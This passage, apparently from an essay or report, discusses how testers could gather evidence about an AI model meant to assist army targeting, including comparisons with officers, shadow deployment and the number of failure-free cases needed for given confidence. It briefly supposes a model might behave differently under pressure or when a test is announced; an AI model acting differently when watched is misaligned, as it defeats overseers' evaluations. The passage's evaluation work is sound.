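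Testers could gather more convincing evidence by first giving the model and experienced officers the same cases, changing one fact at a time, such as the number of children nearby. The model should do at least as well as the officers, and keep doing so when testers reword the case, put pressure on the model or don't announce a test. The testers should use the exact version that the army will install. The model could then run beside a real targeting staff for some months without influencing their decisions, and investigators could find out afterwards what had been in the buildings.

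A model that handles 300 independent test cases without a serious failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1 in 100, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and those cases have to resemble the war in which the army will use the model. An army that replaced its model every few months would have to repeat all the tests each time.
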